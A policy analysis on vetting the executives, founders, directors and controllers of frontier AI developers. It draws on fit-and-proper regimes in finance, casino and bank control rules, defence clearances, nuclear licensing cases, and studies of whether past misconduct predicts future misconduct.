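Most of the recent reforms shrink the regime. In October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to check that these employees were competent and suitable. The FCA expects its proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what they spend on complying with the regime, which implies that they now spend roughly £430 million.

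The regulators also want to stop approving some senior managers in advance. The firm would vet the candidate and notify the regulators, who could still act against the person later. The changes depend on the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which was before the House of Commons in late November. If it passes, the regulators hope to introduce the new rules in the second half of 2027.

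The FCA acknowledges that it could end up with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers gave a blunter warning in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Some respondents to the Treasury's consultation worried that a firm might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its group headquarters. An AI company that vetted its own chief executive would face even more such pressure.

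Ireland is moving in the same direction. Its central bank plans a 60% cut in the number of financial roles that need its approval, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026). An external review had found that Ireland's list of these roles was much longer than other countries' lists.

The complaints are mostly about how many people vetting covers, not whether it is worth the cost. Many of the firms that want fewer approvals would still have regulators assess the most senior people. A regime for AI leaders might cover only a few dozen people, so its total cost would be small. The complaint that certificates are a formality is more worrying for AI, because a small regime could have the same problem. If nearly everyone passes a yearly check, the people who carry it out may become less careful.

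The PRA now counts a controller as a senior manager if they have significant influence over the day-to-day running of a bank. Controllers already needed approval as owners, but those who help to run the bank must now also answer for what goes wrong. An AI regulator would want a similar rule for a founder who steps down as chief executive but still runs the company.

### A test that can expand

Regulators can extend a test as broad as "fit and proper" to new kinds of behaviour without a new act of Parliament. In July 2025 the FCA made a rule under which serious bullying, harassment and similar behaviour between colleagues can break its conduct rules at non-banks, as it already could at banks. The rule covers about 37,000 more firms, according to CMS's *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services*. The FCA published its final guidance on 12 December 2025, in *Tackling non-financial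 misconduct in financial services* (2025), and both the rule and the guidance took effect on 1 September 2026. Neither applies to earlier conduct (Birketts, *FCA final guidance on non-financial misconduct*).

The guidance also explains when behaviour outside work might affect whether someone is fit and proper. Linklaters' *FCA finalises non-financial misconduct guidance* reports that 95% of the 79 respondents supported having the guidance.

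Regulators have good reason to look at how managers treat their staff. An executive who humiliates people for bringing bad news will hear less of it, and at an AI developer the bad news might be a failed safety test. Punishing someone for raising a concern is also a misuse of authority, so it bears on the executive's integrity.

Deciding where such a test should stop is harder. The lawyer David Hamilton reports in *Non-financial misconduct* that critics think the FCA is stretching its remit. The treatment of social media is the part most relevant to AI. Lawful expression is allowed, but Mondaq's *Non-financial misconduct under the spotlight* notes that controversial views may still raise concerns if they suggest a material risk that the person will break the rules. An AI executive who wrote that safety regulation was a waste of time might seem to present this risk. A regulator could then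 reject the executive for a policy opinion while believing it was assessing their character.

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, also relies on judgement but divides the assessment differently. It considers a person's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, and the time they can give to the job. It also considers whether the board as a whole has the right mix of knowledge and skills. It sets rough thresholds for some of these criteria. For example, it normally presumes that a chief executive has enough experience after ten recent years in banking or finance, if a significant part of that time was in senior posts.

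For AI developers, the criteria on independence and on the board as a whole may be more useful than the one on reputation. Every director could be honest and still owe their seat to the founder, and a regulator who assessed only each director's honesty would miss this.

### Lists of disqualifying events

The United States relies more on lists of events that disqualify a person. A healthy bank can usually appoint a chief executive without asking its regulator first. New and troubled banks have to give notice of senior appointments, and the regulator can object on grounds that include character and integrity. For everyone else, the lists of disqualifying events are the main barrier.

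Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars anyone convicted of a crime involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering from working for, owning or controlling an insured bank unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) consents. The ban also covers people who avoided a conviction by entering a diversion programme, in which a prosecutor drops a case in return for, say, treatment or community service. For certain financial crimes, such as bank fraud, the ban lasts at least ten years unless a court makes an exception.

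Section 19 used to apply to many people whose offences were old or trivial, and Congress relaxed it in 2022. Most offences now stop counting seven years after they were committed, or five years after the person's release from prison. Some minor offences, such as shoplifting and using a fake ID, stop counting after one year.

FINRA applies a similar rule, called statutory disqualification, in the brokerage industry. The grounds for disqualification include any felony conviction in the past ten years, some lesser convictions, certain court injunctions, and bans by other regulators. A firm that wants to employ a disqualified person has to apply to FINRA, usually with a plan to supervise them closely. Officials therefore use their judgement only about disqualified people whom a firm is willing to sponsor.

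The two approaches lead to different mistakes. Section 19 would not bar the finance director in the earlier example, who gave a false answer about an inquiry into her expenses, because no court had convicted her, but British regulators could refuse her. A man convicted five years ago of stealing from a shop where he worked may need the FDIC's consent to become a bank clerk, even if he has been honest ever since. A British bank could weigh the conviction against his later record.

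Lists of disqualifying violations would be easy to apply to AI developers, and executives could see in advance whether they qualify. Lists are also harder to abuse, since a government that disliked a developer's chief executive would have to win a case against them before it could use the list. But a list works only if courts or regulators have already caught the person, and wealthy executives can afford to fight a case for years or settle it without admitting anything. Some misconduct, such as lying to a board, may not break any law on the list.

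A regulator with broad judgement can consider a lie that never reached a court, but two officials may read the same file differently, and the person concerned may not know what standard they have to meet. An AI regulator could limit this problem by using a short list for the clearest cases, such as recent convictions for fraud or perjury, and confining its wider judgement to whether the person had deceived regulators, auditors or their own board. This would leave out bullying and most private conduct, so the regulator would miss some people whom the FCA might reject, but an executive's opinions would be harder to use against them.

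### What would need a licence

British regulators can refuse a bank's choice of chief executive because they license the bank. A bank that ignored them could lose its permission to take deposits. AI developers do not need a comparable licence, so refusing or later withdrawing approval of their executives would have little force until a law tied approval to something developers need, such as permission to train or release a frontier model.

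Bans on individuals can work even where companies need no licence. American courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as directors or officers of any public company, and British courts can disqualify company directors for up to 15 years. Legislators could add a list of disqualifying events to an existing disclosure law. New York, for example, could require anyone named on a developer's ownership statement who has a recent fraud conviction to get the state's consent before helping to run the company.

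The duty of responsibility would be even easier to adopt. It needs a rule for the company to follow and a document naming the person responsible for compliance. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Both states could require each developer to name an executive responsible for each duty. They would also have to give a regulator the power to penalize that executive.

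References between employers would need a law covering every major developer, since a company gains little by being candid about its former staff if its rivals are not. Senior people often move between AI companies, so even a handful of developers could learn a good deal about candidates from each other. But references would be least useful for the most powerful people, because a founder who has run the same company from the start has no recent former employer to provide one.

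## Who would be vetted: executives, directors, founders and owners

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but has less than 1% of the shareholder votes. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, stopped running it in 2019. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Page still has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, because most of their shares carry ten votes each. Together they can replace the board, which can replace Pichai. A rule that vetted only chief executives would miss both founders. Vetting directors as well would cover them, since they sit on the board, but they could resign their seats and keep their votes.

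### Routes to control

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is also its founder, chairman and, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), its "largest and controlling shareholder". *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, puts his share of the votes at more than 61%. Vetting Meta's chief executive would therefore cover the person who controls the company today, but Zuckerberg could hire someone else for the job and keep control.

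Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, has been part of his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it was preparing to list on the stock market, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under the charter described in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, choose 51% of the board, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Musk has most of the Class B shares, so nobody can remove him from these positions without his vote.

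If Musk died or became incapacitated, control of SpaceX would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages his trusts. The company's prospectus doesn't name these people, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) points out.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, choose a majority of the board. Neither share earns its holder any money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares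 for its founders before the IPO*, so a list of large shareholders could easily omit him.

The title "founder" does not reliably show who controls a company. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann is not in the voting group, although Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the seven cannot agree, their share of the vote splits in the same proportions as the public's votes. That share disappears once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

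The trustees Lichtenberg names are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is an Anthropic executive. Anthropic says that directors appointed by the trust already make up most of the board. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

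The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the OpenAI company that builds the models. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has criticized OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the foundation can also halt a model's release. The two boards overlap, and David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both at once, according to the foundation. But Paul Christiano is a full member of the foundation's board and only a non-voting observer on the company's, so a list of the company's voting directors would leave him out. He also joined the committee that oversees safety across the whole organization, the foundation announced.

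These structures can change. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to modify the agreement behind its current structure if that agreement made a stock market listing difficult. Formal powers can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

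Large investors do not always have control in proportion to their investment. Amazon and Google, for example, own Anthropic shares that generally carry no votes. A supplier may have leverage without owning any shares. Axios reported that SpaceX has a contract to provide Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month. The contract may give SpaceX, which Musk controls, some influence over a competitor.

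An engineer with no say in who runs the company could still steal a model or plant a secret loyalty in it if they can copy its weights or alter it without supervision.

### A test for who to cover

A regulator could vet anyone who is able, alone or with a few people they act with, to train, release or secretly alter a frontier model, or copy its weights, without anyone else's agreement. It could also vet anyone who is able, alone or with such a group, to replace the people whose agreement they need. Vetting by job title would be less reliable, because a list of titles that fit one company would not fit the next.

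| Who | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Page and Brin | Yes | Together they can replace Alphabet's board |
| Pichai | Yes | He can replace managers who object to an order |
| Anthropic's seven voting founders | Yes | They vote through a shared company |
| Anthropic's trustees | Yes | They choose most of the board |
| Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Yes | They choose the company's directors |
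| Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic | No | Its shares generally carry no votes |
| An engineer who can copy weights alone | Yes | Nobody else has to agree |
| An engineer who needs a colleague's approval | No | The colleague can refuse |

The last two rows give companies a reason to improve their security. A developer that required a second person to approve every change to a model and every transfer of its weights would have fewer engineers to vet and would be harder to steal from.

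The test is less precise than a percentage because officials would have to decide who acts together, and a founder might deny having any arrangement with an old friend on the board. But a percentage threshold can miss people who share control. Disclosures under New York's law would probably not name Page or Brin, because neither reaches its 50% threshold.

The test also covers more people than it might seem to. At Anthropic, it covers seven founders and four trustees, in addition to the other directors and any engineers. A regulator could keep the regime small by vetting only controllers and senior executives itself and checking how companies vet their engineers.

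### How banks and casinos vet owners

US regulators already vet people who seek control of a bank, whatever their job titles. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, a person who wants to acquire control of an insured bank must normally give its regulator 60 days' notice. The regulator can block the purchase if the buyer's competence, experience or integrity suggests that the deal would be against the interests of depositors or the public. Buyers must disclose their recent business activities, any criminal charges, their finances and the source of the money for the purchase.

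Control means the power to direct a bank's management or policies, or to vote at least 25% of any class of its voting shares. Regulators often presume control at 10%, and they count people who act together as one buyer.

The phrase "any class" would matter a great deal in AI. Amodei's 2% is far below 25% of Anthropic, but the founders' company holds the only Class F share and the trust holds the only Class T share, so each has 100% of a class.

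The Act reviews people only when they acquire control, a gap that matters more for AI than for banking. Regulators examine a bank's founders when the bank applies for its charter and deposit insurance, but AI founders never went through a similar review. An AI law copied from the Act would cover anyone who bought control of SpaceX from Musk but not Musk himself, so it would have to give existing controllers a deadline to apply. Heirs are easier to deal with. A person who inherits control of a bank must tell the regulator within 90 days, and a similar rule for AI would at least identify Musk's successors.

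In Nevada, a casino licence is a privilege that the state can revoke, and applicants must prove their good character, honesty and integrity. Investigators examine tax returns, bank records and business deals to find out where an applicant's money came from, and the applicant pays for the investigation. At publicly traded casino companies, anyone with more than 10% of the voting shares usually has to apply, although institutional investors can get a waiver. Regulators can also require smaller shareholders to apply, including those who have held their shares for years.

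Nevada's casino regulators have good reason to distrust job titles, because organized crime used respectable owners as fronts for decades. After the regulators refused Frank Rosenthal a licence in 1976, he stayed at the Stardust casino in Las Vegas under titles such as entertainment director, and many people believed he was still running it. A founder who failed an integrity check might likewise keep running an AI company under the title "chief scientist".

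The financial inquiry would be less useful in AI. It is good at finding hidden partners and criminal money, so it might reveal that an AI investor was fronting for a foreign government. But most of a founder's wealth is likely to be shares in their own company, and tracing it would do little to show whether they lie to their board.

Nevada's system also gives officials dangerously broad discretion. They can refuse an applicant for any cause they consider reasonable, and the applicant cannot challenge the refusal in court.

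### Excluding people at defence contractors

A company that wants to do classified work needs a facility clearance, which is a government decision that the company can be trusted with secrets. Its senior management official, the person with ultimate authority over its operations, must have a personal clearance, as must the people in charge of security and of the programme against insider threats.

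Other directors and officers can sometimes avoid this if the company formally excludes them. The board must pass a resolution that names them and states that they will have no access to classified information and that their positions do not allow them to harm the company's performance of classified contracts.

An AI regulator should copy that second condition. An outside director who attends four meetings a year might satisfy it, whereas a controller who can dismiss the entire board could not, even if they never opened a classified file. But the rule is enforced through government contracts, so a developer that sells mainly to the public would have less to lose by not complying.

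### The character of a nuclear company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to judge the character of a company's management as a whole. The Atomic Energy Act lets it consider an applicant's character when deciding on a licence, and the NRC had to work out what this meant in two disputes that ran through the 1980s.

The first concerned the South Texas Project, where Houston Lighting & Power was building two reactors. NRC investigators found that construction workers had intimidated the inspectors checking the quality of their work. Opponents of the plant argued that the company had let its main contractor, Brown & Root, do as it liked, and had made false statements to the NRC. The commissioners ruled in 1980 that the NRC could deny a company a licence solely because it had abdicated responsibility, or knowledge of what was going on.

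The licensing board then considered the company's honesty, its willingness to follow the rules, and what it had done to correct its failures. By then the company had replaced Brown & Root. In 1984 the board found no reason to refuse a licence on grounds of character. Further hearings followed, partly about whether the company had held back a consultant's critical report, but the company eventually got its licences.

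The other dispute was about restarting Unit 1 at Three Mile Island. The 1979 accident happened in the neighbouring Unit 2, but the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut too. Opponents of a restart alleged that Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had falsified leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident, that managers had misled officials about the accident's severity, and that reactor operators had cheated in their licensing exams. Investigations confirmed the cheating, and in 1984 the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over the leak tests.

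The commissioners asked whether there was reasonable assurance that the licensee had enough character to run the plant safely and obey the rules. They considered only conduct with a rational connection to safe operation, such as candour with the regulator and acceptance of responsibility for safety. They looked at the whole pattern of behaviour, including attempts to put things right. A new subsidiary of the same parent company was now in charge of the plant, and many of the people implicated had left or moved to other jobs. In May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to allow the restart. Unit 1 started up again that October, after being shut for more than six years.

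This test would suit AI better than a general inquiry into someone's character, because it would limit a regulator to questions such as whether managers told assessors the truth about safety tests. The South Texas ruling on abdication of knowledge would also make ignorance a poor excuse, much as Britain's duty of responsibility does.

The outcomes are less encouraging. The NRC could accept both companies partly because they had changed who was doing the work, which ordinary utilities can do without much disruption to their owners. At a developer whose founder holds most of the votes, the founder may be the person who needs replacing and also the one who decides on replacements. Both companies also had enormous investments at stake, which may have made it harder for the NRC to refuse them, although two cases are too few to show that it did.

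### When the founder fails

Suppose a developer's founder is also its chief executive and holds 60% of the votes. A regulator establishes that she ordered staff to hide a failed safety test from government assessors, and finds her unfit. The board agrees and wants to dismiss her, but she can use her votes to replace the board first.

The least disruptive remedy for the company is recusal, in which the founder keeps her shares but promises to stay out of decisions about safety and dangerous models. The company can still use her expertise on other work. But everyone who enforces the promise would know that she could fire them, and she has already shown that she will tell people to deceive an assessor. Recusal makes more sense for a minority owner or a director with a conflict of interest.

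A voting trust would transfer an AI founder's voting rights to trustees but let her keep the financial returns on her shares. The Pentagon can require a similar arrangement when a foreign company owns an American defence contractor. The owner must hand its voting rights to US citizens with security clearances, but it keeps the profits and a say in a few fundamental decisions, such as whether to sell the company. An AI founder's trustees would have to choose the board without taking instructions from her.

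However, a few trustees would then control a frontier AI developer. They would need vetting too, and if the government chose them, it could gain much of their power over the company's models. They might also be cautious or inattentive owners, since the company's success would not make them rich. An independent panel could propose the trustees, and a court could settle any dispute about whether they were independent.

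If Nevada finds a shareholder of a casino company unsuitable, the company must stop paying them dividends, stop them voting and try to make them give up their shares, if necessary by buying them. Casino companies' charters often let them force such a sale. Wynn Resorts used this power in 2012 to buy out its largest shareholder, a company controlled by the businessman Kazuo Okada, for about $1.9 billion, roughly 30% below the shares' market value. Investigators hired by Wynn had accused Okada of making improper payments to foreign gambling regulators, which he denied. The resulting lawsuits lasted six years, and Wynn paid about $2.4 billion to settle them.

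If a regulator ordered the sale of a controlling stake in a leading AI developer, few buyers could afford it. The sale might also give control to someone the regulator has not vetted. Shares with extra votes usually become ordinary shares when their owner sells them, which gives the remaining extra-vote shares a larger portion of the total vote. If Page sold all his Alphabet shares and they converted, Brin's share of the votes would rise from 25.3% to about 33.6%. SpaceX warns investors that if Musk sold enough of his Class B shares, another holder or group could gain the power to choose most of the board. The regulator would have to vet the likely successors before ordering a sale.

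Revoking a company's licence requires no buyer or trustees, but it punishes everyone else at the company and its customers. The threat is less credible against larger developers, because hospitals, banks and government departments might depend on their models. A narrower penalty would stop the company from training new frontier models but let it keep running those it has already released. That would still be expensive for a company whose competitors were releasing better models every few months, so a founder might well accept a voting trust to avoid it.

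For this founder, a voting trust backed by the threat of a ban on new training seems the least bad option. It would remove her control quickly without the need to find a buyer, and she could get her votes back if she won an appeal. It could still fail if staff loyal to her refused to work for the trustees. OpenAI's board faced similar staff resistance in 2023.

The problem would be easier to solve at a company where several people share control. The founders' share at Anthropic earns no money, so if it were moved into a trust, its owners would lose influence but no income. If only one of the seven owners failed the vetting, the other six could in principle continue to cast the vote, provided their company's rules allowed it.

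These remedies would do little about a developer abroad. An American regulator could bar a Chinese company from selling its services in the United States unless its controllers passed an integrity check, but the company could decline and keep serving the rest of the world. If it published its model weights, as DeepSeek has done, Americans could download them anyway. Officials would also struggle to check foreign records, especially if a founder had their own government's protection. A strict national rule might encourage some founders to move, although a developer that depends on American investors, data centres and customers would find that hard.

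## How well past records predict later misconduct

Removing a founder from control of her company for something she did years ago makes sense only if people who have misbehaved before are more likely than others to misbehave in the future. Researchers have tested this for financial advisers, lawyers, investment firms and chief executives, but not for the leaders of AI companies. They generally find a link, but its strength depends heavily on the type of earlier misconduct. Even where the link is strongest, most people with a bad record don't misbehave in any given year.

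### Financial advisers with a record

The best data come from the United States, where FINRA publishes the disciplinary histories of financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the records of about 1.2 million people who worked as advisers between 2005 and 2015. FINRA sorts the entries into 23 categories, and the paper counts only six as misconduct, including final penalties from a regulator, dismissals after allegations, and customer complaints that ended in a payment. It excludes personal bankruptcies and complaints that the customer lost or withdrew.

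By this measure, 7.28% of advisers had a record, and 0.60% got a new entry in a typical year. Advisers who already had a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to get another entry, or roughly 3% a year. The difference remained among advisers at the same firm, in the same county, in the same year, so it doesn't arise only because offenders tend to work at bad firms. Bad luck doesn't explain it either, because 27% of advisers with one entry had a second by the end of the study, compared with the 2% or so expected if entries fell on advisers at random.

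The risk was highest soon after the misconduct and then fell.

| Time since misconduct | New entry that year | No new entry that year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 11% | 89% |
| Five years | About 4% | About 96% |
| Nine years | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Average adviser | 0.60% | 99.4% |

Some of the 11% may be double counting, since a single bad scheme can produce complaints from different customers in different years. But double counting is unlikely to explain why advisers with past misconduct were still offending at more than twice the average rate nine years later.

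An entry from last year is a serious warning, because the table shows that an adviser who has one is about 18 times as likely as average to get another soon. But a regulator who fired everyone with such an entry would be wrong about nearly nine in ten of them, at least over the next year. The rates also imply that people with records commit only about a third of new misconduct, so banning all of them would leave most of it in place.

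The study measures complaints and penalties, which are imperfect measures of dishonesty. About half of the misconduct entries came from customer disputes, and a firm may settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more. The payments were usually large, though, with a median of $40,000, and Egan and colleagues got similar results when they counted only clear cases of dishonesty such as fraud and unauthorized trading.

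### Lawyers and their application forms

American states investigate the character of everyone who applies to become a lawyer, asking about convictions, debts, driving offences, past jobs and often mental health. In *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015) tested whether applicants' answers helped predict later misconduct.

The study compared all 152 lawyers who had joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992 and been disciplined by the state by 2009 with a random sample of lawyers admitted in the same years who had never been disciplined. It then excluded seven disciplined lawyers whose files were missing, which left 1,343 people across both groups. Connecticut disciplined about 2.4% of all the lawyers it admitted in those four years.

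The disciplined lawyers did have worse histories. On their applications, 5.6% of them had reported a criminal conviction, compared with 2.1% of the others, and 23.8% had overdue credit accounts, compared with 7.2%. But each of these facts made only a small difference to the risk of discipline. With other factors held constant, overdue accounts raised the risk by 2.7 percentage points and each traffic violation raised it by 0.4. A conviction seemed to raise it by 1.1 points, but that result could easily have been chance. Being male raised it by 2.5 points, almost as much as overdue accounts, though no bar examiner would reject an applicant for being male.

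The researchers called the predictive power of the applications "extremely low". *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) reports that a statistical model with access to all the data identified only two of the 145 disciplined lawyers.

That result understates how well the data predict discipline. The model was counted as predicting discipline only if it estimated a lawyer's risk at above 50%, and almost nobody reaches 50% when discipline is this rare. A cruder rule, flagging everyone with overdue credit accounts, would have caught about 24% of the disciplined lawyers and also flagged about 7% of the rest.

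The better objection is a practical one, that few regulators would bar someone from a profession over a roughly 5% chance of discipline. LSAC's *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, a summary of the same research, points out that even a fact that doubles an applicant's risk raises it only to about that level.

The Connecticut study also relied only on what applicants had told the state, which did not independently check their criminal records. Not one file mentioned discipline for academic misconduct, although 40% to 60% of American undergraduates in the late 1980s admitted to cheating. More thorough investigators might have found better predictors. Levin thinks even complete histories would not justify rejecting any particular applicant, because so few lawyers are ever disciplined.

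Little other research exists on lawyers. A 1992 study of 52 disciplined lawyers in Minnesota found that applicants with troubled histories were four times as likely to commit misconduct, but one of its authors later conceded that the study was small and unscientific. Some years after her own study, Levin wrote in *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)* that hers and the Minnesota study were still the only published attempts to test the American bar's character checks.

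### Florida's conditional lawyers

Florida admits some lawyers conditionally, usually because they have had problems with drugs, alcohol or their mental health, and monitors them for part of their early careers. It admitted 20 lawyers this way in 1998 and disciplined four of them over the next ten years. Of the 24 it admitted in 1999, it disciplined six. The combined rate is 23%, compared with 2.4% of the Connecticut lawyers over a longer period.

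Supervision may partly explain why Florida's examiners appear so good at predicting misconduct. A supervised lawyer is more likely to get caught, and can also break rules that don't apply to other lawyers. Florida reprimanded one lawyer for failing to turn up for drug monitoring, which an ordinary licence does not require, even though the evidence indicated that the lawyer had stayed sober.

The figures come from a confidential study that Levin could not obtain, so nobody outside Florida's bar authorities can tell how many of the ten had harmed a client. The groups are also tiny. The figures still show that knowing officials were watching did not keep all of these lawyers out of trouble.

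### Fraud by investment firms

Frontier AI developers are more like investment firms than like solo lawyers. In *Finding Bernie Madoff*, Dimmock and Gerken (2011) studied 13,853 American investment firms using the forms they had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2001 and 2006, which list past violations and conflicts of interest. They then searched SEC cases up to 2010 for firms that had defrauded their clients, and worked out when each fraud took place so that they were predicting the fraud itself rather than its discovery.

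Dimmock and Gerken estimated how many frauds an investor could have avoided by staying away from the firms their model rated riskiest. In an earlier version of their paper, the model caught 150 of 517 cases (29%) when set to wrongly flag 5% of clean firms, with each year of a fraud counted as a separate case. It also raised 2,673 false alarms, about 18 for every case it caught. The published version, *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (2012), adds that the avoided frauds accounted for over 40% of the money clients lost.

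This result can't be compared directly with the two lawyers out of 145, because the two studies scored their predictions differently. Dimmock and Gerken note that their model would have predicted no frauds with a 50% cut-off like the one in the Connecticut study. On a comparable scale, the investment forms are better predictors than the lawyers' applications, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

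In the model, past violations predicted fraud, but so did business features unrelated to anyone's character, such as paying for client referrals, trading directly with clients, and using an in-house broker instead of an independent one. These arrangements give a firm a motive to cheat or remove an outsider who might notice. The model therefore partly measured opportunity, and a regulator can change an AI firm's opportunities for misconduct without judging anyone's honesty.

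The model also did worse on the frauds that most resemble the misconduct people fear from AI leaders. It detected 24.2% of the frauds that senior executives organized or knew about, compared with 29% of all frauds. Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) likewise found that fraud by rogue employees was easier to predict than fraud by a whole firm. Among firms with no violations of any kind on their forms, the model detected a substantially smaller share of frauds, and its remaining predictors were conflicts of interest and weak monitoring.

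Most of the violations were minor, such as filing a document a few days late, and firms had to report sister companies' violations as well as their own. One hedge fund manager disclosed a criminal conviction because an executive at a sister company had got into a bar fight. A regulator who knew how serious each violation was and who had committed it might predict fraud more accurately than this model.

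### Chief executives with speeding tickets

The study closest to vetting individual leaders is *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2014). It used background checks to find out whether chief executives of companies that had published false accounts had committed offences outside work, including drink-driving, drug offences, domestic violence and traffic violations. The theory was that people who ignore minor laws may also ignore major ones.

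In an early draft, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2011) matched 110 companies that the SEC had pursued for accounting fraud with 110 similar companies that it had not. At the fraudulent companies, 20% of chief executives already had a record when the fraud began, compared with 5% at the others. The pattern held even when the researchers counted only speeding tickets.

The researchers also tested whether company culture explains the link between records and fraud, since badly run companies might both hire reckless people and commit fraud. They compared the chief executive with the chief financial officer at 75 of the fraudulent companies. The SEC was more likely to name executives with records as perpetrators. Company culture can't explain this difference, because both executives worked at the same company.

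This is the best evidence that private lawbreaking is linked to dishonesty at the top of a company, but it is limited. Twenty per cent of 110 is only 22 people. Four-fifths of the chief executives at fraudulent companies had clean records, so a vetting officer who relied on this check would have passed them. Davidson and colleagues also chose their sample so that half the companies were fraudulent. Very few companies are fraudulent in general, so the great majority of chief executives with speeding tickets never commit accounting fraud. They acknowledge that their samples are small and include only frauds that the SEC detected and acted on.

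The study also found that chief executives who owned expensive cars, boats or houses were no more likely than others to commit fraud themselves. But the longer they stayed, the more common fraud by other insiders and honest accounting errors became at their companies, and the weaker the board's oversight grew. The researchers suggest that a boss who is careless with money runs the company less strictly.

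### Old convictions and private affairs

Law and Mills (2019) found in *Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection* that financial advisers with criminal records from before they joined the industry were over 30% more likely than other advisers to attract customer complaints and engage in misconduct later. Complaints against them were also more likely to end in an award or a large settlement.

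Law and Mills regard an old conviction as a meaningful warning, and it does predict misconduct statistically, but much less strongly than past misconduct as an adviser does. If an adviser's yearly risk of misconduct is normally about 0.6%, the risk is 30% higher, or about 0.8%, for an adviser with an old conviction, and about 3% for one with a record of misconduct as an adviser. The two studies define their terms differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain fully.

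Adultery is even less related to a person's job. In 2015 hackers published data from 36 million accounts at Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people, which researchers used to identify its users. They studied police officers, financial advisers, white-collar criminals and senior executives, according to UT News' *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows*. *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) found that advisers with misconduct records were twice as likely to have used the site, as were defendants in SEC cases. An earlier draft, *Do Personal Ethics Influence Corporate Ethics?* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2016), found that companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used it were more than twice as likely to engage in two forms of corporate misconduct.

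These results suggest that, contrary to a common view, people's private lives have some bearing on how they behave at work. But they don't give a regulator a good reason to investigate marriages. The risk of misconduct is small even when doubled, and without stolen data the regulator would have to question people about their affairs and hope for honest answers. Officials could also use these investigations to collect a lot of embarrassing material about an executive they disliked.

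### Why some records predict better than others

Misconduct in the same kind of job seems to be the best predictor. A broker who sold unsuitable investments last year has the same customers this year, and probably the same sales targets. By contrast, nobody has yet seen how a law graduate with unpaid credit cards handles client money or court deadlines. Deborah Rhode, a scholar of legal ethics, complained that character checks on lawyers come "both too early and too late", because they happen before applicants have faced the pressures of practice but after they have spent years and a lot of money on training.

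Research on doctors fits this pattern. One study that Levin describes compared a control group with 235 doctors whom state medical boards had disciplined. Disciplinary action was strongly associated with unprofessional behaviour that supervisors had recorded in medical school, and less strongly with poor grades and test scores. Medical students already deal with patients and colleagues, so their supervisors were watching them do something close to a doctor's job.

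The age of a record matters too. The Connecticut lawyers' trouble began, on average, 10.7 years after they joined the bar. Even among financial advisers, whose records are much more relevant to their work, most of the extra risk had disappeared after nine years. Many bar applicants committed their offences in their late teens or early twenties, and people usually become less impulsive as they get older.

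How a candidate answers investigators' questions is also evidence, and collecting it doesn't depend on old records. Studies of American police found that officers who later faced discipline were more likely to have left things out of their life histories, or contradicted themselves, when they applied for the job. This gives some support to the rule in security clearance and banking decisions that a false answer can be worse than what it hides. The finding may not hold for executives, whose lawyers might check every answer.

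### Misconduct that nobody records

Every study here counts only misconduct that someone noticed and recorded. Clients are more likely to report a broker who loses their savings than a lawyer who adds a few hours to each bill, because they may never find out about the extra hours. The typical investment fraud in Dimmock and Gerken's data ran for five and a half years before the SEC took action, so a firm could have a clean record while it was stealing from its clients.

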